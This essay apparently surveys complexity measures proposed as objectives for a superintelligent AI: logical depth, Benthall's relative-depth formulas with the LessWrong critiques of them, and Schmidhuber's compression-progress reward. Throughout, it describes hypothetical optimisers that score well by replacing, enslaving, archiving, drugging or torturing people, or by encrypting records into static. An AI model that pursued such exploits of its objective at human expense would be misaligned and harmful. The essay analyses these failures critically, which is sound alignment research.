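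In this version, the score of an n-bit object x is the length of the shortest fast program that produces random samples from some set S. The set must contain x, and x must look typical of it, meaning that no fast program much shorter than log₂|S| bits can output x when given access to the samples. A program counts as fast if it takes about n log n steps.

Both programs need the time limit. Without one, the sampling program could simulate the whole history of the cup or the universe, and the score would stay tiny for the reason given above. If only the sampling program had a limit, its set would be a rough imitation of the ideal one. A slow program could then use the differences between the two sets, and the score would probably keep rising even after the cream had mixed completely.

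Aaronson's measure gives low scores to both order and noise, because a short, fast program can print zeros or random bits. For a half-mixed cup of coffee, the program has to describe the boundaries between coffee and cream, which may take many bits. Aaronson conjectured that the score would rise and then fall as the cream mixes in, but he had no proof, and he thought that computing or even approximating the score was almost certainly intractable. So nobody knows what would score highest. But half-mixed coffee is his own example of a high score, and a universe full of it would be worth no more than a universe full of paperclips.

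### The coffee automaton

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette wanted a measure they could compute, and settled on apparent complexity, K(f(x)), where f blurs x. Blurring averages out random detail and leaves the larger features, so a random picture becomes a plain grey one with a short description.

They tested it on a simulated cup, a two-dimensional grid with the cream and coffee in separate layers at the start. In one model the particles interact, because two of them can't occupy the same place. A cream particle moves only by swapping with an adjacent coffee particle, and the pairs that swap are chosen at random. In the other model, the control, the particles move randomly without affecting one another. The researchers blurred the picture of the cup at different times, compressed it with the ordinary program gzip and recorded the file size.

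For the interacting particles, the file size rose, reached a maximum comparable to the width of the cup, and then fell. For the control, the complexity provably never gets large, since in a cup n cells wide it is at most a constant multiple of log(nt) after t steps.

The paper appeared in May 2014. A few days later Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, found a serious error in it. Aaronson and colleagues announced the error on 3 June. A theorem Liggett published in 2009 implies that the interacting cup never becomes complex either. The average shade of each region is almost exactly what probability theory predicts, and it changes smoothly from the top of the cup to the bottom, so a short formula describes the whole blurred picture.

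The bump in the data probably came from rounding. The program rounded the proportion of cream in each region to the nearest shade of grey. Where the true proportion was close to the border between two shades, it could round one region up and its neighbour down by chance. This left a ragged line of random pixels across the cup, which made the gzip file larger. The researchers had spent a section of the paper on removing these "border pixels", but they now think they didn't remove them completely. Aaronson took responsibility, writing that he could have noticed the problem if he'd looked at the data more carefully.

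They still defend the general idea and blame the choice of model. Carroll had already said in a comment on Aaronson's 2011 post that cream in an undisturbed cup probably spreads evenly, and that he had poked the cream in his picture with a spoon. In a later podcast, he suggests photographing a cup before, during and after mixing, and says the middle picture will make the largest file. He also says the paper is still unpublished after about ten years.

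The episode shows how much the score depends on coarse-graining, the choice of which details to keep and which to average away. A rule for rounding shades of grey was apparently enough to create complexity where there was none. Aaronson and colleagues had themselves asked whether results from a blur chosen to suit the human eye would reflect the coffee or only "quirks of the human visual system". They answered that there are physical reasons to prefer some choices over others. Particles affect their neighbours, and large features are easier to observe than small ones, so it makes sense to average over nearby points.

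That's a reasonable answer for someone studying fluids, but it doesn't help much with ranking futures. If we average the Earth over blocks a kilometre wide, we keep the weather but lose every person. If we keep detail down to the size of a molecule, the random motion inside a mountain contains more information than everything people have ever written. We choose a scale in between because it captures people and the things they care about, so the choice already depends on our values.

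An optimiser can also exploit any fixed scale. Suppose the grid of 100 by 100 cells is again blurred in blocks of 10 by 10, and a coin toss for each block decides whether the whole block is cream or coffee. The blurring leaves this pattern unchanged, and describing it takes about 100 bits, the most that 100 blocks in two shades allow. The future with the highest apparent complexity is therefore random noise again, but in larger blocks.

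### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist and information theorist, proposed measuring the time it takes to produce an object instead of the length of its description. Finding the right program to time takes some care, because the very shortest one might be slow while another, only a few bits longer, is fast. The definition therefore includes a significance parameter, s. In notation close to that of Complexity Explorer, a site for online courses, the logical depth of x is

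depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where |p| is the length of a program p and T(p) is the number of steps it takes.

If we wrote programs by tossing coins, a program 20 bits longer than another would be about a million times less likely to come up. Setting the parameter s to 20 therefore means ignoring any account of the object's origin that is more than about a million times less likely than the best one. Depth is then the least computing time that any of the remaining accounts requires.

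A million zeros are shallow, because the short program that prints them is also fast. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since the best program stores the string and prints it. A table that gives the result of perfect play from every possible chess position is probably very deep. The rules of chess are short, but nobody knows how to compute the table from them without an enormous search.

Bennett's extreme example of a deep string is K₀, an infinite string that records whether each computer program eventually stops. Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops, contains the same information in a form so compressed that its digits look random. Yet K₀ is deep and Ω is shallow, so depth doesn't measure information. K₀ already contains the results of computation that someone with Ω would still have to do.

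Depth also differs from complexity in the ordinary sense. A simple cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off according to their neighbours, produces intricate patterns very quickly, so those patterns needn't be deep. Half-mixed coffee needn't be deep either because, as Aaronson points out, a program that has a map of the boundaries between coffee and cream can fill in the particles in nearly linear time.

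The main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) states it as "A fast deterministic process cannot convert shallow objects to deep ones". A fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The argument for deterministic processes is short if we use a close variant of the definition above, in which an object is deep when every fast program for it contains many redundant bits. Suppose that a simple, fast process turns x into y, and that y is deep. Adding the process to the end of any fast program for x gives a fast program for y, which must contain many redundant bits. The process is too short to account for more than a few of them, so the rest are in the program for x. This holds for every fast program for x, so x was already deep.

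Bennett (1994) illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient. Turning into bacteria would reduce the nutrient's free energy, just as ordinary bacterial growth does, so the second law of thermodynamics allows it. The nutrient stays sterile because complexity can increase only slowly, as it did over the geological time in which life began.

### An ethics of depth

Logical depth is appealing as a measure of value because things like a forest, a language or a person took a long time to form and could not be replaced quickly. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that organised complexity has intrinsic value and that logical depth is a satisfactory measure of it, as a first approximation. They want an ethics that any agent could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that can explain the value of a symphony or a planet full of microbes as well as that of a person.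 They also suggest that a utilitarian could use the growth of organised complexity as a utility function in place of human happiness. Their position comes close to both the identity claim and the maximisation claim.

Vidal and Delahaye chose logical depth after rejecting several alternatives. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system relative to its mass, but a painting then scores zero because no energy flows through it. Counting the energy that went into making an object also fails, because an ingot of aluminium takes a lot of energy to produce and isn't complex. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random objects. Depth avoids these results. Vidal and Delahaye also favour it because it is based on the shortest explanation of an object, which a good scientist would prefer, and because it gives more value to things that would be harder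 to rebuild.

Vidal and Delahaye's ethics has three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever preserves and increases it. A mathematician who proves a theorem increases organised complexity. Writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that pays for libraries protects the library. Vidal and Delahaye would preserve things that have no present use, because such things may become useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did in the theory of relativity. But they don't regret the loss of the vacuum-tube computer, since later machines do everything it did.

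As with Kolmogorov complexity, copies add almost nothing to the depth of a collection. Vidal and Delahaye conclude that it's less serious to destroy one of 100 copies than the last one, and that a member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a common one. Copies can still have indirect value if they help people create something new. It may also be right to delete something that's easy to reconstruct. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had good reason to keep large tables of prime numbers, but a modern computer can regenerate them when needed.

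This treatment of copies depends on measuring the depth of everything together, and Vidal and Delahaye list four other possible goals. Suppose three people, or three countries, could have depths of 10, 10 and 1, or else depths of 6 each:

| Goal | Quantity to maximise | 10, 10, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum of the depths | 21 | 18 |
| Egalitarian | Lowest depth | 1 | 6 |
| Elitist | Highest depth | 10 | 6 |
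| Nashian | Product of the depths | 100 | 216 |

They don't choose between the goals, and they say that any theory with a measure of value faces the same choice. That's true, since utilitarians also disagree about totals and averages, but the choice matters more here because the different goals support different parts of the ethics. Their verdicts on spare books and rare species depend on the collective goal, under which a duplicate is nearly worthless. Protecting each person equally requires a goal that counts people individually.

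Vidal and Delahaye answer several objections, with mixed success. They reasonably point out that a high price doesn't show that a work of art has ethical value, and that people can enjoy an airport novel while thinking it more important to save the last copy of a great one. They treat intentions as relevant to blame but not to how bad the outcome was. They say that a murderer is complex too, but that he has destroyed complexity and may destroy more, so society should restrain him without killing him.

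They're less convincing about equality. They admit that a strict application of their ethics seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They reply that equal rights suit democracy and make society work better. That would make equality a useful policy that we should drop if inequality turned out to produce more depth.

Vidal and Delahaye give a similar answer about dictatorship. They accept that we should prefer totalitarian societies if somebody established that such societies were better at preserving and creating organised complexity. They believe that democracies do better, and perhaps they're right. But most people who oppose totalitarianism do so because of what it does to its victims, and their opposition doesn't depend on which system preserves and creates more complexity.

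Happiness also has a secondary place in the theory. Vidal and Delahaye say that pleasure and pain evolved to help organisms survive, and that happy people build richer lives and relationships. This explains why happiness might promote depth, but not why the happiness of a dying man, who has no time left to build anything, should matter.

### Deep but worthless

Vidal and Delahaye mention Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of its transactions, as a real example of something with great depth and intrinsic value. Miners extend the record by guessing numbers until one passes a test, which takes an enormous number of attempts. A program that produces the record quickly has to store the successful numbers in full. A shorter program can leave out part of each number and repeat the search, but it takes vastly longer to run, which is why the record is deep.

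Zenil (2018), in the non-peer-reviewed preprint *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, uses the same example as an objection. He says that mining consumes electricity and natural resources and increases the depth of the world without any evident benefit. People do find the currency useful, but they would lose nothing by switching to a way of securing the record that used fewer resources and served them equally well, even though the new record would be much shallower.

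A long table of answers to satisfiability problems is an even clearer case. Each problem is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and solving it means finding out whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. A short program can go through all the formulas up to a certain size in order, try every combination and record 1 for yes or 0 for no. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years to establish that a single formula had no solution. Cleverer methods solve many formulas quickly, but nobody knows one whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables on the hardest formulas. If no such method exists, a fast program presumably has to store much of the table, which makes it far longer than the shortest program and means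 the table is extremely deep.

In Arbital's schema, π₁ is to protect forests, libraries and people, and π₀ is to turn as much matter as possible into computers that extend the table. The slow growth law doesn't prevent this, because depth takes a lot of computing, which π₀ provides.

Forests and people will produce more organised complexity in the future, as Vidal and Delahaye could reply, but a machine built to produce depth would almost certainly produce it faster. Zenil makes the related point that humans may become irrelevant to the theory if a more efficient way to increase depth appears. Vidal and Delahaye also can't dismiss the table as easy to reconstruct, because it's one of the hardest things to reconstruct that anyone could make. Some of the answers might help engineers to plan or design something. But nearly all of them concern formulas that nobody would ever ask about, and nobody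 could ask about any of them if the computers had replaced all the people.

The egalitarian goal would block this plan if each person counted as a separate component, since destroying anyone would lower the minimum. But the protection would then come entirely from the decision to count people, because the same rule would protect them whatever we measured instead of depth. Another possible fix is to measure depth relative to human history, so that a table unconnected with that history would score low.

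### Estimating depth

No general procedure can compute logical depth. Vidal and Delahaye reply that the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which people still approximate and use. The comparison only partly holds, because compressing a file gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, and we have no similar limit for depth. Discovering a shorter but slower program for an object may raise our estimate of its depth, and then finding a fast program of about the same length lowers the estimate again. An estimate could therefore be far too high or far too low, and we'd have no way of knowing which.

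Vidal and Delahaye give the first million digits of π as an example of large logical depth. A simple program for π can be slow, but other short programs produce a million digits in seconds. Once s is large enough to allow one of these faster programs, most of the apparent depth disappears.

It's also unclear which history the measure should cover. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the computation behind a human being begins at birth, at the origin of life or at the beginning of the universe, but leave the question open. Solis (2022), defending a rival theory in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, argues that human works count as complex by this measure only if we include the history of their makers. But then a microprocessor has its designers' depth plus its own, so every artefact could be more complex than whoever made it.

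The formal definition avoids that absurdity by looking only at the object, but this creates problems for art. If a short, fast program could generate a melody, the melody would be shallow even if a composer had spent a year on it. Vidal and Delahaye respond to the similar case of minimalist art by saying that the computation may lie in the new relations between the work and the world. They may be right, but nobody has a method for calculating the depth of those relations.

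### Ordinary harms

A theory of value should help answer moral questions, most of which have nothing to do with filling galaxies. Zenil thinks depth offers little guidance on whether to give to charity, torture an animal or kill a neighbour. Killing a neighbour might increase or reduce depth, depending on what the neighbour would have done and what happens because of the death. Having a child might add to the world's depth, or use up resources and reduce it in the long run.

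As Vidal and Delahaye say, any theory that judges actions by their results has to cope with uncertainty. But a utilitarian who can't foresee the distant effects of torture still knows that it hurts now, and that this counts against it. Depth doesn't provide even this immediate reason against torture. Vidal and Delahaye hold that hurting a person is bad because it damages their structural richness. Some injuries do that, but an hour of agony that leaves no lasting damage needn't reduce the victim's depth, and may well add to their memories.

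Killing a person destroys something deep, but if we measure the depth of the world as a whole, the loss is smaller than one might expect. Much of the computation that produced a human being took place over billions of years of evolution, and its results survive in everyone else. The world loses only what was unique to the victim. By this measure, killing one of two people who had led nearly identical lives would be a minor loss.

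Zenil also objects that a defender of depth can explain away almost any counterexample by saying we can't foresee how depth will eventually increase. He compares this to religious arguments about a plan too large for us to see. He still sees merit in the measure, because it gives sensible results on funding science and building museums, and may explain why people value old masterpieces. But for immediate decisions he would use an estimate of unnecessary pain and suffering instead, and keep depth as a general long-term guide.

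## Logical depth relative to human history: a proposal and how it fails

A machine that maximised logical depth might replace everybody with computers and extend a table of answers that nobody wants. To prevent this, we could try to count only the depth that has something to do with people. Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at UC Berkeley, suggested a formula for this on LessWrong in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* (2014), and other users looked for ways to break it. He posted it within a week of hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley about his book *Superintelligence*. The talk was on 12 September, according to *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute that arranged it.

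### Depth that builds on humanity

Benthall asked what you would want an omnipotent machine to optimise. He called this machine a supercontroller, meaning something perfectly effective at raising a chosen function of its surroundings, whether or not it resembles a mind. He wanted to avoid the end of human history. If a machine killed us all and wiped out our memories to make paperclips more efficiently, he wrote, it would be as if we had never existed. He wanted a function that would preserve human history and let it continue without anyone having to specify what humans value, which would be very hard to do if the complexity of value thesis is right.

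He wanted the future to be deep, because he wanted it to be interesting and still evolving, but he also wanted it to be ours. Maximising D(u), the logical depth of the future universe u, would achieve only the first. So he turned to relative depth. D(u/h) is the computing time needed to produce u from a nearly shortest program that can consult h, a record of humanity up to the moment when somebody gives the machine its goal. Benthall proposed to maximise

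f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

He expected f to be high for futures that start from human history and expand on it. He also thought f was very conservative, since any computation that didn't depend on human history would lower the score. He warned that the machine might become needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life. He acknowledged that nobody can compute logical depth and that representing h and u would be difficult.

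The formula does roughly the opposite of what Benthall intended. D(u/h) is the work that remains for someone who already has the human record. Suppose u is a finished translation of the *Iliad* and h is a draft of the first half. The draft saves half the work, but it would save none if u were a table of prime numbers. The ratio f is therefore the fraction of the work that the human record does *not* save, and it reaches 1 when human history is useless for producing the future. Benthall defended f as a measure of dependence on humanity until he realised this late in the discussion.

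The definition of D(u/h) covers futures that nobody could predict from the human record h, because the program may include whatever facts the record lacks, just as a program for a million coin tosses includes the tosses. One reader was unsure what D(u/h) meant, because relative depth seemed infinite or undefined for a future in which an AI killed everyone by means of an astronomical phenomenon missing from the record.

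### Brains, factories and archives

A commenter, Manfred, asked why the best future should contain humans. He argued that the Sun could do many deep things that would be bad for us. Even a machine restricted to a human brain could overwrite it with a program that solves satisfiability problems, or make its neurons fire in a pattern that encodes the running times of Turing machines (idealised computers). Benthall answered that killing people to make room for a fast solver would increase D(u), the denominator of f, and so count against the plan. He thought the machine would do better to compute things that take humanity as their input, and that it might speed up human history using either living people or many simulations of them.

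The denominator does grow, but so does the numerator. Human history is hardly any help with arbitrary satisfiability problems, so each step the solver takes adds about as much to D(u/h) as to D(u). Suppose the human record has a depth of 100 and the universe contains nothing else, so that f is zero. If a solver then does 900 units of work, and we assume that depths simply add, D(u) is 1,000, D(u/h) is 900 and f is 0.9. After another 9,000 units, f is 0.99. (Benthall made the same assumption about adding depths, but the figures are invented for illustration and don't come from the discussion.)

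Manfred accepted the point about the denominator and changed the example. In the new version, the machine makes people act as the parts of a giant computer, with each person carrying out one small step on instruction. The computation might be deep, but the people enslaved in it wouldn't enjoy it. Benthall named this the Universal Chinese Turing Factory, partly after John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. He predicted that the factory would score poorly, because its results wouldn't depend on its parts being human. He contrasted it with a "Montessori World" where everybody makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. There, he said, humanity would be the algorithm rather than just a part of the machine.

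Most people would want a measure of good futures to draw that distinction, but f ranks the two futures in the wrong order. If the factory's results have nothing to do with humanity, h doesn't help produce them and f is close to 1. Art about the human condition is easier to produce from a record of humanity, so the Montessori World scores lower.

While writing this reply, Benthall began to suspect that his mathematics was wrong. He wondered whether K(u/h), the Kolmogorov complexity of the universe relative to humanity, would be a simpler measure. But random noise scores highest on that measure, because the human record doesn't help describe it. Manfred doubted that depth could separate the two worlds in any case. Both are planets full of people, and at the level of fundamental physics there is no obvious reason for one to be deeper than the other. The factory looks simple only if we describe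 it in terms of jobs and instructions, so the result would depend on the scale we choose, as it did with the cup of coffee.

Another reader asked why deep futures should best reflect what people want. Benthall replied that h would include our DNA, our psychology and our political and social structures, which are all products of a long and intensive computation that the machine would have reason to keep. He imagined the machine running many simulations of human history from the present onwards, with varied starting conditions and random disasters. He expected that futures in which a disaster killed much of humanity would score lower than those that extended the full complexity of human experience.

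The reader suggested that the machine could instead scan everyone's brain, store the data in a maximum-security facility, and have robots kill the living and start again. A guarded archive might survive disasters better than people would. Benthall replied that f would not favour starting again because this would waste the computation humanity had already done, which repeats his earlier mistake about f. He also said the archive would still count as maintaining human existence, and compared it to freezing sick people until somebody finds a cure. But people who arrange to be frozen hope to be revived, and f gives the machine no reason to revive anyone.

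The same reader added that a machine could make full use of human history by doing the opposite of whatever humans would have done. Benthall admitted that he hadn't thought of this. The problem would remain even if he corrected the formula. A machine needs to know what people want in order to thwart them systematically, so a future designed to frustrate us could depend on human history as heavily as one designed to please us.

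A third commenter imagined that people might produce the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them. Benthall replied to a milder example in the same comment but not to this one. Elsewhere in the discussion, he claimed only that f would prevent the destruction of humanity, not that it would create a utopia. His position is consistent, but it implies that a world of tortured people would be a success.

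He also suggested that D(u) is so hard to compute that the machine would get bogged down and pose no threat to our existence. The commenter pointed out that this is true of any function that's hard to optimise, so it's no reason to choose logical depth in particular. The goal was also meant to make the machine protect us, which it could hardly do if it were that bogged down.

### The one-time pad

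Manfred also used cryptography to show that an object can be deep relative to one body of knowledge and shallow otherwise. A one-time pad is a string of random bits that the sender and receiver share. The sender encrypts a message by flipping each bit where the pad has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the result is 1101. Someone with the pad can reverse the flips, but to anyone else the result looks random.

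Suppose Alice encrypts a deep message, such as a long table of answers to satisfiability problems, with a one-time pad and sends it home. It is intercepted by a spy, Bob, who doesn't have the pad. For him, the encrypted table is as shallow as a string of coin tosses, because the shortest program that outputs it just stores and prints it. Given the pad, a much shorter program can compute the table from scratch and then apply the pad. That program is very slow, so the same string is deep relative to the pad.

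If the machine uses part of human history as the pad, it can make D(u/h) enormous while keeping D(u) small. For example, encrypting a table with a depth of 1,000 so that its absolute depth is only 10 gives an f of 100, although Benthall had said that f always lies between 0 and 1.

The machine would also have to destroy the pad. If a copy remained anywhere in the universe, the shortest description of the universe would store the pad once, compute the table and encrypt it, so D(u) would be large as well. Benthall designed his original formula to preserve human records, but under it a future could score extremely well by being full of apparent static, once the machine had erased the human records it used as the key.

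Benthall replied that a random string shouldn't affect depth much, because adding random bits to the end of the fastest suitable program for an object doesn't make it take longer to run. He also said that the record of humanity is deep, whereas a pad is shallow. In his first point, Benthall overlooks the rule about program length. The fast program was the one that stores the encrypted table, and once we have the pad, that program is no longer close to the shortest, so the definition excludes it. On his second point, a deep record can contain plenty of random material, such as lottery draws and the noise in photographs. Manfred had already said that the pad needn't be perfectly random, as long as Bob has no simple way to separate it from the message.

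Benthall accepted that something was seriously wrong with his formulas. He agreed that the idea needed a toy model and a proof, and invited Manfred to work on it with him.

### Two more formulas

By the time Manfred brought up the one-time pad, Benthall had already revised his formula once. He started from the slow growth law, which says that deep objects can't arise quickly from shallow ones, and pretended for the sake of intuition that depths add. Under that simplification, a future that grows entirely out of human history has D(u) = D(h) + D(u/h). His new formula was

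g(u) = (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u),

which equals 1 for such a future. But if a future owes nothing to humanity, D(u/h) equals D(u), so g equals 1 + D(h)/D(u), which is higher.

One step in his derivation suggests how this happened. He compared h with a later record of humanity, h′, and wrote that D(u/h′) would be greater than D(u/h). D(u/h′) should be smaller, because the later record contains more of the finished work and leaves less to compute.

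After the exchange about the pad, Benthall explained that he was trying to select universes in which humanity is responsible for as much of the depth as possible. Simply minimising D(u/h) wouldn't do, because it might lead the machine to flatten the globe. A featureless world takes little work to produce with or without a human record. He therefore suggested maximising the difference

D(u) − D(u/h),

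which is the amount of work the human record saves. He noted that this was like the opposite of his original proposal.

We can compare the three formulas on three invented futures, again assuming that depths add. Let D(h) be 100. In future A, the machine does 1,000 units of computing unrelated to humanity. In future B, human history continues for another 900 units. Future C is a sealed archive that contains only the human record.

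| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | f | g | D(u) − D(u/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignores humanity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B: builds on humanity | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 100 |
| C: sealed archive | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |

Both f and g rank A first, although nothing human remains in it. An almost blank universe, with D(u) and D(u/h) both equal to 1, scores even higher on g, at 101. The difference ranks A last, as it should, but doesn't distinguish B from C.

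Choosing other numbers wouldn't break the tie. If depths add, the human record can't save more work than it took to produce, so the difference can never exceed D(h). Benthall's reply about the one-time pad already implied this limit, since he wrote that, roughly speaking, relative depth is always more than D(u) − D(h). A future reaches the limit as soon as it contains the whole record, after which a million more years of human history add nothing to its score. So the formula no longer rewards the interesting, evolving future that Benthall had set out to secure.

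### Defending the difference

Benthall adopted the difference in a follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, and imagined two timelines. In the first, human life continues for another couple of thousand years, perhaps at a faster pace. In the second, crystals cover the Earth and power the production of grey goo, self-replicating machines that spread through the galaxy. He compared the timelines at points where the universe has the same depth. In the first timeline, the quickest way to reach the later state is to continue from the human record, so the difference is positive. In the second, the record doesn't help to produce the goo, so the difference is zero.

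That reasoning is sound, but it only shows that B beats A. A powerful optimiser would also consider every other future it could bring about. One reader suggested that it might put people in stasis pods and superheat the Moon. Benthall correctly answered that heat adds entropy, not depth. He then improved the example by replacing the hot Moon with fractal grey goo. He wrote that D(u) would then be high and D(u/h) would be something like D(u) − D(h), but he wasn't sure what would happen if the goo became complex enough to reproduce human patterns.

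By this estimate, frozen people surrounded by goo get a difference of D(h), the highest possible score. With the figures above, the goo would give D(u) = 1,000 and D(u/h) = 900, the same as in future B.

Another commenter expected the machine to put h through a scrambling function many times and tile the universe with the result. Password systems do something similar, called key-stretching, to slow down guessing. Benthall objected that copies of one scrambled block would have limited depth. He was right about copies, but the machine needs only one long scrambled version of the whole record. If the scrambling rule is short, fast and reversible, either version can be computed quickly from the other, so the two must be about equally deep. A universe of this gibberish would therefore score about 100, the same as the civilisation.

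One reader worried that the machine might keep people drugged in pods and play them carefully chosen sounds and pictures, because that would be an efficient way to make the universe easy to work out from the people in it. Benthall replied that choices are among the most computationally complex things humans do, so the results of free choices would be deeper than those of control. He conceded that he hadn't argued for this. Even if he is right, the difference would be no higher than D(h), which the pods could also reach.

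The same reader asked what the formula added, since the proposal seemed to rely almost entirely on h. If programmers can give the machine a full description of humanity, they could simply tell it to preserve everything described. Benthall answered that it's easier to describe everything that might matter about us than to identify what is essential. This is a reasonable point about writing h, but, as the reader replied, a simple instruction to preserve humanity could use the same description. Another commenter doubted that even the description would be easy, because you couldn't be sure it included everything important unless you knew it included everything.

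Benthall also hoped that h would bring human values into the formula indirectly. If h recorded our brains and culture in enough detail, it would contain our values, even if nobody could yet locate them. But a machine can hold a complete account of what people want without acting on it. To narrow this gap, he suggested replacing D with a weighted average over all the programs that could produce the universe, with the weights perhaps depending on the complexity of each program's starting data. The formula would then give some credit for continuing any human process already under way, including our attempts to work out what is right. He admitted that the advantage would be marginal. It would also apply equally to wars and frauds already under way.

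One objection was that human history produced the machine, so whatever the machine did next, including making paperclips, would continue human history. Benthall had a good answer. The paperclips would count only if humanity were necessary for producing them, or at least part of the quickest route, and there are much quicker ways to specify a universe of paperclips than to simulate the people who invented them.

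Benthall said his real interest was in practical questions about machine intelligence, and that superintelligence was a distraction except as a guide to what we should do now. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) rejected the scenario that had prompted the proposal. He argued that an agent could take over the world in that way only if it could rapidly improve its own predictions by modifying itself, and that such self-improvement has important limits.

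### The stubbed toe

The commenter who raised the possibility of torture also proposed a much more modest test. Suppose that a minute from now he will either stub his toe (outcome A) or not (outcome B). He saw no reason why Benthall's formula would rank B above A, since stubbing his toe might make the world slightly deeper or slightly shallower relative to human history. If the formula gets many ordinary choices like this wrong, a weak AI that followed it wouldn't make people better off, so nobody could gain confidence in the formula by trying it on a small scale. The designers would have to put it into a powerful AI without first seeing it work.

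Benthall thought they were discussing different problems, since he was trying to preserve human existence and the commenter was worried about his toe. The commenter replied that the toe is the easier problem because it involves only two outcomes, while a function that preserves humanity has to rank survival above every alternative that a powerful and inventive intelligence might devise. He said he would be very suspicious of any solution to the larger problem that couldn't solve the smaller one.

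Benthall disagreed, arguing that survival was the easier problem. He wrote that humanity continues to exist while people stub their toes all the time, so we have come close to solving the problem of survival but have made little progress on preventing stubbed toes.

He was right that a safeguard needn't settle every small question. But people survive today without an all-powerful machine rearranging matter to raise a score. Once there is such a machine, our survival depends on how its formula ranks a living humanity against everything else it could make. The toe example tests this kind of comparison on a small scale. Even if we judge the formula on survival alone, Benthall's final version, the difference, gives a living civilisation and a sealed archive the same score.

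## Rewarding gains in compression, and agents built to be curious

A person watching random static would soon get bored, despite its high Kolmogorov complexity. A completely dark room is just as boring, although it takes almost nothing to describe. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, says both are boring because the observer has nothing to learn. He therefore measures how an observer changes while getting to know an object, instead of scoring the object by itself.

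### Bits saved by learning

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out the theory in four steps.

1. The observer stores everything it senses and does. Schmidhuber thinks a human brain has room for this. A life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and half the brain's synapses, at six bits each, could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of it.
2. A compressor looks for regularities in this history and uses them to encode it in fewer bits.
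3. Whenever the compressor learns a better way to encode the history, the observer receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved. This saving is called compression progress.
4. A reinforcement learner, a program that finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, chooses what to do next.

In symbols, the reward is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤ t+1)),

where h(≤ t+1) is the history up to time t+1, p(t) is the compressor at time t, and C is the number of bits the compressor needs. The old and new compressors both have to encode the same history, so the observer can't earn anything just by collecting more data.

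Some invented figures show how this works:

| What the observer receives | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A song it knows by heart | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| A new song in a style it can learn | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

Static earns no reward because no compressor can shorten it, and the familiar song earns none because the observer has already found its patterns. Rewarding compression gains therefore avoids the main fault of Kolmogorov complexity, without the rule for blurring the picture that apparent complexity needed. Which details count as random now depends on what the observer can learn.

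Schmidhuber calls an object beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits needed is falling. A listener may therefore still find an old song beautiful after it has stopped being interesting. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder for most people to find, and that listeners who have studied its principles tend to enjoy it more.

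An observer can't increase its total reward under this formula by forgetting things and relearning them. If it wiped its compressor, the code for its history would get longer, and the negative reward would cancel whatever it later gained by relearning. But the formula measures only what this one observer learns. If we used it to judge futures, we'd have to decide whose learning matters, and an AI that followed it would count its own learning.

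As an account of human interest, the theory rests mostly on examples. Schmidhuber recalls grinning at himself in a mirror as he learned to juggle, and his daughter grinning the same way when she first stood up. He proposes testing the theory by having people predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding it is, to see whether the reward peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. The New Atlantis (2009) objected that much creative work does the opposite of stripping things down. Even if simple fractal equations underlie a Jackson Pollock painting, it argued, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber could answer that people enjoy finding the pattern, and need the painting to do so. That may be true of some viewers, but probably not everyone who loves the painting is still learning to compress it.

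### What Schmidhuber claimed in 2009

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit in New York. In Arbital's entry on unforeseen maxima, Yudkowsky and others write that Schmidhuber also proposed gain in compression over time as "the best and most moral utility function for an AI". Yudkowsky told the story again in a 2016 talk at Stanford, joking that Schmidhuber had solved the problem of friendly AI by finding the one true utility function. MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of that talk.

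Both accounts come from the person who stood up to object, so they may make the claim sound bolder than it was. The New Atlantis report, published during the talk, describes a robot in a dark room, the appeal of music, and an artist who could supposedly draw President Obama's face in five lines, but it doesn't mention any claim about morality.

Schmidhuber's writing is more modest. In the 2008 paper he says that the real goal of many intelligent systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity should help them do so. He explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity may be harmful and "kill the cat". His *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* combines the curiosity reward with any external reward, such as food, for example by adding the two. In 2011 the LessWrong user XiXiDu asked him by email about making AI friendly, and published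 his answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. In his reply, Schmidhuber quoted a paper of his in which the survivors of a competition between AIs decide in hindsight which values are "good".

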